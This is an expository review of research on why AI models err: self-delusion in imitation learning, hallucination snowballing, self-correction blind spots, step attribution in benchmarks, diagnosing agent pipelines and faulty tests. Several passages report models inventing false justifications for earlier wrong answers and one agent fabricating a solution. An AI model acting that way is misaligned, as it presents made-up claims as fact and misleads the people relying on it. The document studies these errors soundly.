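Douglas and colleagues describe a related error about what the agent will do next. In a card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time regardless of the later choices, and everything else loses. If the players in the training data chose at random, only a third of the winning games start with a diamond, so an agent that imitates winners will start with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet it would win every game it started with a diamond, because it would then imitate the winners and choose two more.

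The hidden common cause is the player's skill. A first diamond usually came from a random player who would later spoil the hand, and the model acts as if its own later moves would be just as poor. Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this, raising the share of games that start with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, repeated retraining converges to the best possible play, provided the original players made every possible move at least some of the time.

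In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, a network that imitated winners scored 0.71 when it moved first, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. After two rounds of retraining, it scored 0.83. However, the measured mismatch between the network and the players it had learned from was slightly higher at the end than at the start (4.63 compared with 4.48). This increase does not contradict the theory, which guarantees a decrease only in the limit, but it makes it less clear that the network played better because retraining removed this particular error.

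### Do language models build on their own false statements?

For a language model, the actions are words, and θ is whatever the writers of the training text knew that the text doesn't reveal. Suppose a user writes x₁, the model writes x₂ and the user replies with x₃. According to Ortega and colleagues, the model should use

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ)

which leaves out P(x₂ | θ, x₁), the evidence from its own words. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author have usually looked, so the model may go on as if the name were established. This could explain some hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. They offer it only as an illustration and leave tests on full-scale language models to future work.

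There is good evidence that models add new false statements to support earlier ones. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, both long superseded, on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always started with "yes" or "no", were often wrong, and then invented a justification. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When the researchers presented such justifications separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false ones as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

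So ignorance of these facts can't be the whole explanation. But checking a claim is a different task from producing one, so the comparison changes the task as well as removing the earlier wrong answer. The questions were also chosen to be too hard to answer in one step.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied longer factual answers from models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, it was 1.71 times as likely. The largest model had a lower rate of unsupported claims in both cases, but the difference was greater after supported claims (29%, compared with 74% for the smallest model) than after unsupported ones (about 50%, compared with about 80%, judging by these factors).

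Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, which could make both false without one causing the other. Chakrabarti compared claims within answers that contained both true and false ones, but this controls only for differences between answers. He also used a stronger model to adjust the word probabilities as the answer progressed, which reduced unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. He kept the average disagreement between the two models fixed, but the adjustment still drew on the stronger model's knowledge, so it may have supplied facts as well as preventing one error from leading to another.

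Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a better-controlled experiment. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured whether it updated the total correctly in turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models became, including models with over 200 billion parameters that were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors. Because the researchers set the history themselves, a difficult stretch of the task can't have caused both the earlier errors and the later ones.

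The effect may depend on how hard each step is. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models only had to add one to a written counter at each step, and the counter stayed accurate where the running sum had failed.

### Other explanations

Past errors can therefore cause new ones, even when the model isn't missing any information about the task. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the text contained everything the model needed, so it can't have mistaken its own answers for evidence of an unseen fact about the sums. It might have treated them as evidence of an unseen fact about the writer. Someone who has got sixty sums wrong will probably get the next one wrong, so a good predictor of that person would produce another error. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar, that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors. The same result would follow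 if the model simply continued the pattern.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the model has to say "yes" or "no" before it has done the necessary reasoning, and that the rest of the text must then support that answer to be coherent. When they asked for the reasoning first, the models made no errors on one of the three sets of questions and far fewer on the others. This also fits self-delusion, if the hidden fact is the calculation that a human writer would have done before answering.

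Two other accounts don't mention hidden knowledge. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to associations between sequences of words, and says that a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens these associations. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), an early deviation may persist because nothing in the network strongly pulls the text back.

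Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, blames a lack of examples in which someone corrects a mistake. He gave 14 models the same error in two positions, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and measured

blind spot = 1 − P(correct final answer | error is the model's) / P(correct final answer | error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate is lower for errors in its own answer than for the user's errors. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5%, and the errors included ones as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, which can be corrected without hidden knowledge. However, these errors were inserted. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made naturally, but presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to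 10.8%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. This shows that the models could correct many of the errors, but it doesn't count against the idea that they treat their own text as evidence. In ordinary writing, "Wait" signals that the writer has noticed a mistake, and a model that treats it as that signal will check for one.

A more direct test would vary what the writers knew. Researchers could train one small language model on reports by people who had checked the facts and another on reports by people who had guessed, with the true answer appearing later in both. If they then made each model start with a guess, self-delusion would lead only the first model to expect the true answer to match its guess. A general tendency to stay consistent should lead both models to expect a match.

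### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning shows a model the consequences of its own actions rather than those of an informed expert. Douglas and colleagues suggest this is one reason the training makes language models more capable. The training can remove a self-delusion only if the score depends on the hidden fact. If the person or program scoring the answers can't tell whether Maxwell wrote the paper, the model will not learn to doubt its guess.

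Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors did not affect the Qwen3 models when the models reasoned at length before answering, as reinforcement learning had trained them to do. Their accuracy in turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have shifted them from predicting the most likely continuation toward producing the right answer. But the models also solved each turn without referring to their earlier answers, which could explain the result too, since removing the history helped models without such training.

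Tsui likewise found little or no blind spot in models that reason at length. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem strictly necessary for this. Two models that had only imitated 600,000 written solutions, including errors and corrections, had a blind spot 84.1% smaller than the models they were based on. Conversely, Qwen3 models had gone through reinforcement learning but still showed the blind spot when they answered without reasoning first.

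These results come mainly from arithmetic and mathematics, where a model can work out the answer again. It can't work out who wrote a paper, even if it thinks for longer.

### The network or its data?

In the game with the boxes, the false certainty comes from the training data and the way engineers use them. Any network that fits the recordings perfectly, however large, will predict a prize after every choice, because the recordings contain nothing else. After training on its own choices, the same network can learn to predict a prize with probability ½. It will still open the wrong box half the time, as any network would without information about where the prize is.

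The input format can also contribute, because a network can't treat its own actions differently from an expert's if nothing marks which ones are its own. Chat systems do mark who wrote each message, but the models Tsui tested corrected errors less often in their own messages than in the user's.

For language models, too, the evidence suggests that the cause is training more than a fixed limit of the network. Tsui reduced one model's blind spot by 76.0% by training it on only 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Nearly all the examples came from outside mathematics, although his tests were largely mathematical. This shows that the training data affect whether a model corrects itself, but not that models build on their false statements because the people they learned from had information the models lack.

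## Is the ability missing, or did an earlier step go wrong?

A wrong answer to a task with several steps doesn't reveal which step failed. Suppose a model has to add up the numbers on top of five dice in a photograph. It must find the dice, work out which face of each one is on top, count the spots and add the counts. If the total is wrong, the model may be bad at addition, or it may have added correctly after misreading a die.

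Asking a model about each step separately may not show whether an earlier step caused the final error. The model can fail a question about a step it doesn't rely on in the full task, and a blurred photograph can make two steps fail even though neither affects the other. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) therefore intervenes on the earlier steps by putting answers to them into the model's prompt, then measures how often the final answer is right.

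### The same question under three conditions

Hu and colleagues draw a causal graph for each task. Its variables are the steps, which they call unit tasks, and an arrow runs from each step to the steps that need its result. The direct causes of a step are its prerequisites. In the dice task, finding the top face is a prerequisite for counting the spots, and both are prerequisites for the total. For any step with prerequisites, they define three scores:

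- Natural capability (NC) is the share of correct answers when the prompt contains no answers to the prerequisites.
- Intrinsic capability (IC) is the share when the prompt contains correct answers to all of them.
- Resilience capability (RC) is the share when the prompt contains wrong answers to all of them.

The model's unaided error then splits into two parts:

1 − NC = (IC − NC) + (1 − IC)

Hu and colleagues attribute IC − NC, the error that disappears when the prerequisites are right, to earlier steps. They treat 1 − IC, the error that remains, as a deficit in the final step. The remaining error is an intrinsic limit in the sense used earlier, with the prerequisites as the named external factors. It therefore depends on which prerequisites the graph lists. If the model fails because of an unlisted step, the failure counts against the final step.

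### The contribution of a single step

In one of their tasks, a model has to put pictures from different camera angles into the order in which they were taken. One prerequisite is to work out each camera's viewpoint. Accuracy was 0.27 without help and 0.65 when the prompt contained the correct viewpoints and nothing else. The S-Score is the fraction of failures that supplying a single step removes:

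S = [P(correct | only step i supplied) − P(correct | nothing supplied)] / [1 − P(correct | nothing supplied)]

For the viewpoints, this is (0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.38/0.73 = 0.52.

The N-Score starts with every prerequisite supplied and measures the fraction of successes lost when one of them is withdrawn:

N = [P(correct | all supplied) − P(correct | all but step i supplied)] / P(correct | all supplied)

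If accuracy were 0.80 with every prerequisite and 0.60 without the viewpoints, the N-Score would be 0.25. Both scores count negative values as zero.

The scores are lower bounds on the probabilities of sufficiency and necessity introduced earlier. For the viewpoints, the probability of sufficiency is 52% if the help never turned a right answer into a wrong one, and could be as high as 89% if it did. Hu and colleagues had good reason not to rule out that the help did this, because wrong answers to the prerequisites sometimes raised accuracy.

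### Twelve models on ten tasks

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, CADET, has 10 tasks with images or video. They divided these into 46 unit tasks with over 33,000 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. They tested 12 models that accept pictures and text, including GPT-5.4 and several versions of Gemini, some of which have since been superseded. The table gives average scores for the 30 unit tasks that have prerequisites.

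| | No answers supplied (NC) | Correct answers supplied (IC) | Wrong answers supplied (RC) | Share of unaided error that remains with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 75% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 72% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 46% |

Without help, the models score lowest on the cognitive tasks, which include counting, arithmetic and reasoning about causes. With correct prerequisites, the cognitive score rises from 0.41 to 0.72 and exceeds the spatial and temporal scores, where most of the error remains.

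GPT-5.4 got 59% of the cognitive questions right without help and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 49%, but both got about 84% right when given correct prerequisites. Gemini's lower score without help therefore seems to come from errors in earlier steps.

Usually one prerequisite mattered much more than the others. Supplying only the most useful one gave 84% of the gain from supplying them all, though chance will have raised this figure somewhat if the same questions were used both to pick that prerequisite and to measure its gain. In the picture-ordering example, the most useful prerequisite was not the one the model most often got wrong when asked about it separately. This was common in tasks with many prerequisites, where supplying the one the model most often got wrong gave 36% of the full gain, compared with 76% for the one with the highest S-Score.

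Several steps can also have high S-Scores at once. In a task about counting notes in sheet music, supplying a correct hint for any one of three perception steps removed between 51% and 59% of the failures. When all three hints were supplied, withdrawing one turned at most 16% of the successes into failures. Each hint could largely replace the others, so their S-Scores add up to more than 1 and, like the effects of the network and the light in the clinic, can't be shares of the error. Replacing one correct hint with a wrong one did far more harm than withdrawing it, turning between 27% and 73% of the successes into failures.

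### Is a supplied answer the same as a solved step?

Hu and colleagues interpret these scores as probabilities of causation by assuming that giving a model the answer to a step is equivalent to the model having solved it. They argue that supplying the answer is the only dependable way to fix the step's state, because no one can reliably observe whether a model has solved a step internally. That is a good reason to supply the answer, but it doesn't show that doing so is equivalent to the model having solved the step.

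Supplying the answers to earlier steps can leave the model with little to do. In the dice task, the prompt with correct prerequisites contains the number of spots on top of each die, so the model only has to add them. Getting the total right shows that it can add a short list of numbers, which few people would have doubted. The rise in the cognitive score may partly reflect how little was left to do in tasks like this. The number of supplied answers doesn't explain the difference between categories, since the benchmark's own list gives the cognitive and temporal tasks about the same number of direct prerequisites on average (2.7 and 2.6), but the same number of answers can leave much less work in one task than in another.

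In a maze task, the benchmark asks the model at ten points along a path which exit the path leads to. The right answer is the same every time, so supplying the answer to an earlier question would reveal the later ones. Hu and colleagues instead drew the path up to the current point on the picture. Accuracy hardly changed until the last point before the exit, where the drawn line nearly reaches the exit.

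They also tested which parts of the help mattered, using Gemini 3.5 Flash and the smaller Gemma-4-31B. In the main experiment, some correct answers came with drawings on the image, such as a box around an object. Average accuracy was 0.53 with no help, 0.74 with the answers and drawings, and 0.71 with the answers alone. When the prompt contained the questions about the earlier steps but not the answers, accuracy was 0.58. So most of the gain came from the written answers, and little from the drawings or from a reminder of which steps to take.

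These checks can't show whether the supplied answers helped the model reason or made that reasoning unnecessary. We could test this by removing the image and leaving only the supplied answers. If the model still got the dice totals right, we would learn nothing from its score about how it combines the steps when it looks at a photograph.

The effect of wrong answers can also be interpreted in more than one way. They lowered the perception and spatial scores of all 12 models but raised the cognitive scores of 10, with an average gain of 0.04 across all 12. Some of that gain may come from the questions about the earlier steps, which accompanied the wrong answers and, in the separate check, raised accuracy by up to 0.06 in a category on their own. The wrong answers could also contain useful information, because Hu and colleagues chose wrong numbers close to the right ones. If a prompt gives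 six objects when there are five, it still indicates roughly how many to look for. These also aren't the mistakes a model would make by itself, so RC doesn't measure the harm done by a model's own earlier errors.

The scores are easier to defend as measurements of how a model responds to information in its prompt, and Hu and colleagues also describe them this way when discussing the scores' limits. Such measurements are useful to an engineer who could add a separate program that recognises camera viewpoints and passes the results to the model. They are weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a model that is given the right viewpoint may ignore it or fail to connect it with the pictures, and its errors will then count as a deficit in ordering pictures.

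### Sensitivity to a step

Engineers often connect several modules into a pipeline, in which each module works on the output of the one before. This output is usually readable text, so an investigator can correct it and rerun the remaining modules. This avoids guessing what a single network has worked out internally.

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, defines what such an experiment measures. Let E be 1 for a wrong final output and 0 for a right one, let Y be the normal output, and let Y(Iⱼ) be the output after an intervention Iⱼ at stage j. The system is sensitive to the intervention if

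Δⱼ = E[E(Y)] − E[E(Y(Iⱼ))]

is not zero, where the outer E stands for the average over inputs. A positive Δⱼ means that the intervention reduced the error rate. Boman stresses that it doesn't make stage j the unique root cause.

A module's sensitivity, meaning how much the error rate falls when its output is replaced with a correct one, doesn't show whether that module makes mistakes. Suppose 30% of the final outputs of a three-module pipeline are wrong, and only the first module makes mistakes, which the other two pass on. Correcting the first module's output lowers the error rate by 30 points. Correcting the second's or the third's lowers it by the same amount, because the correct output overwrites the mistake. All three modules are therefore equally sensitive, although two of them work perfectly. Conversely, a module can make many mistakes and have a sensitivity of zero if a later module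 corrects them all.

Boman applies the same caution to counting letters, a task at which language models have often failed. These models receive text as tokens, chunks that may contain several letters. If a model counts the letter r correctly once someone puts spaces between the letters of a word, it is sensitive to how the text is divided. But this doesn't show that the tokens hid the information. A model could learn how many r's each token contains and add them up:

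number of r's in the word = Σ number of r's in each token

The spaces may simply make the counting easier. Boman reports no experiments but suggests controls for a related case, where an investigator inserts written reasoning before the model's answer. The investigator would compare the effects of correct reasoning, a slightly corrupted version, and irrelevant text of the same length. Including the irrelevant text would let the investigator check whether an improvement comes merely from having more text before the answer.

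### Faults planted in a search

The best way to test whether repairs identify the real source of an error is to plant the error. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra did this in *When Failures Propagate* (2026), using agents that answer a question by searching several times, where each search can depend on what the previous one found. They corrupted one search, let the agent continue, and checked whether various diagnostic methods could identify the corrupted search.

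In one question, an agent had to name the president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the birth country of Satyo Husodo. The agent normally finds his birth country (Indonesia), then the partner country (East Timor), then its president. Pothuru and colleagues replaced "East Timor" in the results of the second search with an unrelated name, "Chris Harrison", and the agent ended by saying it had not found the president's name. A language model that read the record of the run attributed the failure to the third search rather than the second.

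Two other methods repaired one search at a time, starting from the first, by redoing it with clean documents. Both traced the error to the first search whose repair led to the right answer. One method kept the results of all later searches, while the other let the agent rerun them. In this example, the method that kept the later results correctly traced the error to the second search, and the method that reran them wrongly traced it to the first. The table shows how often each method was right when the planted fault was a false fact and the agent's final answer was wrong.

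| | Fault in first search (91 failures) | Fault in second search (51 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the record | 43% | 49% |
| Repair, later results kept | 88% | 59% |
| Repair, later searches redone | 92% | 14% |

The 14% is probably because restarting the agent after the first search also replaces the corrupted second search with a clean one. The answer then comes out right, so the error is attributed to the first search even though nothing was wrong with it.

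Keeping the later results avoids this but can cause the opposite mistake. If the corrupted search led the agent to look for the wrong thing afterwards, repairing that search may not restore the answer, because the later results still come from the wrong searches. Repairing a later search may then supply the missing fact, so that the later search is wrongly identified as the source of the error. Pothuru and colleagues say their results are consistent with this difference between the methods but don't prove it. In the second column, the difference between 49% and 59% could also be due to chance.

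All three methods were given the right answer, which someone diagnosing a system in use often doesn't have. In about 70% of the runs with a false fact in the first or second search, the agent still answered correctly, perhaps often because a later search found accurate evidence. A method that only looks for mistakes in the record would therefore flag real faults that didn't cause a failure.

### Would the run have succeeded anyway?

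These agents don't behave exactly the same way every time, so a failed run may succeed on a second attempt without any repair. Pothuru and colleagues did not rerun the failed cases unchanged, and they acknowledge that they need this control. Some of the successes that their methods attributed to repairs may therefore have been due to chance.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, describe a design that deals with this problem. After studying where an agent gets stuck, they run it three times on each generated version of a task:

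- In the baseline run, the agent receives no extra message.
- In the rescue run, it receives a message with information meant to remove the suspected obstacle.
- In the placebo run, it receives a message with the same number of bytes and lines but no useful information.

All three use the same task, model and run limits, and both messages arrive under the same rule, which doesn't depend on how well the agent is doing. The researchers also fix the messages and the analysis in advance, so they can't adjust the help after seeing the results.

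The main comparison is between rescue and placebo. A difference between rescue and baseline could come from the interruption itself, because any message might prompt an agent to stop and check its work, much as the word "Wait" did in Tsui's experiments. The placebo message also interrupts the agent, so comparing the two messages isolates the effect of the information in the rescue message. Matching the versions of the task removes differences in difficulty, and repeating the comparison over many versions shows whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce.

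This design gives a sound estimate of the information's effect. It can't show that the obstacle was the only cause of the failures, because a message about another step might also have made the same runs succeed.

### Finding the decisive message

Some systems consist of several language models that have different roles and exchange messages. When such a system fails, an engineer may have only a long record of the conversation. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the "decisive error", the earliest message whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If no single correction is enough, it is the message whose correction would reduce the failure most.

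The definition needs the word "earliest" because replacing the last message with the right answer would reverse any failure. The definition also depends on what a correction may contain. If a corrected first message could include the final answer, the first message would always be decisive.

In one case, three agents had to find a missing character in a program written in the language Unlambda. In message 8, one agent returned incomplete definitions from the web. In message 9, a second agent passed them on without checking, and in message 12 a third made up a solution. Wang and colleagues identify message 12 as decisive because they judge that correcting message 8 or 9 would have helped less. An engineer might still prefer to improve the web search, since the third agent would have had less need to invent anything if it had received complete definitions.

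The estimate that correcting message 12 would have helped most does not come from running the agents again. A language model that knows the right answer writes corrected versions of the messages. A language model then predicts how the run would have ended if the first i messages had been the corrected ones. The credit for message i is the change in how closely the predicted answer matches the right one:

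ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

where S(i) is the similarity after the first i corrections. Each message thus gets credit only for what it adds to the corrections before it, so the credit depends on the order, as it did for the hospitals' ages and outcomes. And since the corrections come from a model that knows the right answer, an early one may give the answer away.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 184 records in which people had marked the decisive error. Averaged over six language models, the method found the marked message in 44.8% of the 126 records from automatically generated teams and 20.7% of the 58 records from hand-built teams. The best earlier method scored 32.3% and 16.7%. The records from hand-built teams are harder partly because they contain about 52 messages on average, compared with about 9 in the others. The scores measure agreement with people who read the records, but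 only a test could show whether correcting the marked message would have saved the run.

### When a repair at the faulty module does harm

An investigator who reruns the pipeline and finds the module with the largest effect may still not know where to repair the pipeline. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied an online shop's customer service agent with four modules that run in sequence. A rewriter clarifies the customer's request, a planner works out what the customer wants, a router chooses a tool (such as the one for cancelling an order), and a response generator writes the reply. Each version of the agent uses the same language model for all four modules.

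A second language model supplied a reference output for each module, and a third rated how far each module's output fell short, from 0 (no fault) to nearly 1. Yoon and Kim combine these severities into a failure index:

F = −Σ log(1 − severityᵢ)

A severity of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the index and a severity of 0.95 adds 3.0, so serious faults dominate. To find each module's contribution, they replaced its output with the reference output, reran the later modules, and measured how much F fell. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the average fall over 500 tasks was 1.02 for the router, 0.82 for the planner, 0.59 for the response generator and 0.36 for the rewriter. Replacing the router's output also produced the largest average fall with the two other models they tried.

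A weakness of this ranking is that a module can rank high because its own output is poor, even if it does little harm to the others. F includes the replaced module's own severity, which drops to about zero when the reference output is used instead. The response generator has no later modules to affect, so this drop is its entire contribution.

Yoon and Kim then tried a repair that an engineer could use. They added five examples of past mistakes, each with its correction, to the instructions of one module and ran the agent on 111 new tasks. The table shows the average change in F, where a positive number means the agent got worse.

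| | Examples added to the router | Examples added to the rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32b | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.013 | −0.402 |

With two of the models, the repair made the agent worse when it was applied to the router, the module that the diagnosis had identified. The difference between repairing the router and repairing the rewriter was statistically significant for these two models but not for Llama. The improvement from the rewriter examples alone was not significant for any model after correction for multiple comparisons, so the evidence that the rewriter is a good place for repairs is weaker than the evidence against this repair of the router.

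The diagnosis was right about how much there was to gain. When Yoon and Kim replaced the router's output with the reference output on the new tasks, F fell by 2.0 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.8 for Llama. Replacing the router's output and adding examples to its prompt both intervene on the same module, but only the replacement guarantees a good output. Rewriting the router's instructions or giving it a stronger model made almost no difference, so each proposed repair needs its own test.

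Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules adapt to the router's usual mistakes, so correcting the router disrupts them. In support, they measured adaptation in 98% and 96% of tasks for the two models that got worse, and in none for Llama. They call this evidence preliminary, and it covers only three models. Their measure also does not directly test whether the response generator relies on the router's mistakes, because it records how often the router produces a better result when its own input improves. If the generator did rely on those mistakes, supplying the correct choice of tool should also have made results worse, but it gave the largest improvement.

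A simpler explanation is that the examples made the router worse at choosing tools. All five showed serious mistakes in the choice of tool, and a model that reads them may start to favour the tools that appear as corrections. In the unmodified agent, F averaged 1.87 when the first tool was right and 4.69 when it was wrong, a difference of about 2.8. If the examples led GPT-4o-mini to choose a wrong first tool in an extra 9% of tasks, F would rise by about 0.25, which would account for all of the observed harm. Yoon and Kim report a different choice of tool in 9.9% of cases, so nearly all of these changes would have to be from a right tool to a wrong one. Counting those changes would show whether the router got worse, or whether it improved and the later modules failed to handle its choices.

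## When is a recorded error the fault of the test?

The experiments in the last section are meant to find the step that caused a wrong final answer. But an answer may be marked wrong because the test is faulty. A test can reject a program that works, or require a solution to a puzzle that has none.

The recorded score is the last variable in a causal graph:

ability, extra demands, format, contamination → answer → score ← scoring rule

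A model can have the ability a test is supposed to measure and still fail because of extra demands, an awkward answer format or a faulty scoring rule. Extra demands are whatever the task requires besides that ability, such as writing out a thousand moves without a slip. Any of these failures can be mistaken for a missing ability. Contamination, which means that the model's training data contained the test's questions or answers, lets a model succeed without the ability.

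The effect of scoring is the easiest to calculate. Let w be the share of answers that really are wrong, s the chance that the rule rejects a right answer, and l the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

recorded error rate = w(1 − l) + (1 − w)s

Suppose the tests in a programming benchmark reject 16% of correct programs and accept no wrong ones. A model that gets 40% of its programs wrong has a recorded error rate of 49.6%, and most of those errors are real. A model that gets 5% wrong has a recorded error rate of 20.2%, and three quarters of those errors come from the tests. As models improve, faulty tests account for a larger share of the recorded errors.

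An investigator can test for each cause by changing it and leaving the rest alone:

| Suspected cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Mark the same answers again with a corrected rule |
| Format or extra demands | Ask the same question in another form |
| Impossible or unclear question | Substitute a sound question of the same kind |
| Contamination | Use new questions, or train a copy of the model without the leaked ones |

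Only the first change needs no new answers, because scoring comes after the answer in the graph.

### Putting the graph on paper

*Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)* (Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf, 2025) proposes that researchers make such graphs explicit when they design or interpret a benchmark. It offers three templates to start from. In the first, a known confounder affects both the question and the result. In the second, part of the effect passes through a mediator, such as the wording of the prompt that presents a problem to the model. The third covers correlations whose common cause is unknown or too complex to model.

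One of Leeb and colleagues' examples concerns multiplication. Earlier researchers had found that language models were more accurate on numbers that occurred often in their training data. Someone who tested random numbers without looking at the training data would still find that models do worse on some numbers than on others, and might conclude that those numbers are "difficult", although the rules of arithmetic are the same for all of them. Leeb and colleagues draw one graph in which frequency affects accuracy, one in which "difficulty" affects accuracy, and a third in which an unknown common cause affects both frequency and accuracy. The original study found only a correlation, so it can't rule out the third graph. Adding texts with the rare numbers to a small model's training data would test whether frequency has an effect.

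Leeb and colleagues also describe an error that goes unrecorded if only the final answer is checked. A chatbot is asked whether a gangster who collects $800 at each stop, with ten minutes between stops, can collect $10,000 between 4:30 and 7:00. He can, because he needs 13 stops, which take about two hours. The chatbot correctly answers yes, but it calculates that the stops take 200 minutes, which would keep him busy until 7:50.

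A causal graph can reasonably be used to plan experiments even if it isn't perfect. But when two groups of researchers disagree about why models failed a test, they usually have different graphs in mind, and only an experiment for which the graphs predict different results will help resolve the disagreement.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known disagreement of this kind began in June 2025 with a study from Apple. It concerned reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. A high score on a familiar mathematics test might come from reasoning, from training data that resemble the test, or from a bigger budget for thinking, as *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, therefore used four puzzles that they could make harder one notch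 at a time:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of n checkers swap places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
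- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (all since superseded), did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental limits to the models' reasoning.

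In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied within days that the test had caused most of these failures. His clearest example was River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted failures on such puzzles against the models. In Blocks World, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, although the scoring accepted any valid one.

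For the Tower of Hanoi, he attributed the recorded errors to the length of the answer. Models sometimes stopped early with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When he asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

The argument about length has a weakness, which Lawsen partly concedes. The models could write 64,000 tokens, which he estimates is enough to solve 12 or 13 disks. The solution for 8 disks takes only about 2,550, at about ten tokens per move. In an earlier version of his reply, he put the limit at about seven disks because he assumed that models write out the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning. He now suggests that models stop before reaching the limit because they misjudge how many tokens they can write.

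Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper, which drops the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers of more than 12 disks. They also reported that the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks, and usually within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves with 10 disks. This is strong evidence against the argument about length, since a model that stops early to save space should still get the moves before that point correct. Impossible puzzles can't explain the River Crossing results either, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

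### What the reruns separated

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that held three, a version with very few solutions. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

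For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. They conclude that the failures come partly from the models' reasoning, not only from the length of the output. But their change shortened each answer without reducing the total number of moves that had to be right. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete all 255 moves needed for 8 disks in only 8% of attempts, whether it gives them in one answer or several.

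Giving the model the method is another way to separate the explanations. Shojaee and colleagues put a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with Checker Jumping. Together with Lawsen's programs, this suggests that the models' difficulty wasn't in finding the solution. The programs are weaker evidence, because a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise that a model may have memorized.

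Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found the same decline in a version that rules out remembered solutions. They labelled 10 disks in random order, asked for only the first c moves, and supplied a rule that determines which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still fell as c grew. They attribute this to tiny errors in the network's attention, the mechanism by which it decides which earlier tokens matter. The errors add up over a long task, and once they cross a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. Under some simplifying assumptions, the accuracy is

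a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways in which a token can go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. For q = 2 this becomes 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares it, for an invented noise rate of 0.0001, with a model that has the same chance of a slip at every step, adjusted so that the two agree at 100 steps.

| Steps | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
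|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance of a slip at every step | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| Errors that add up | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |

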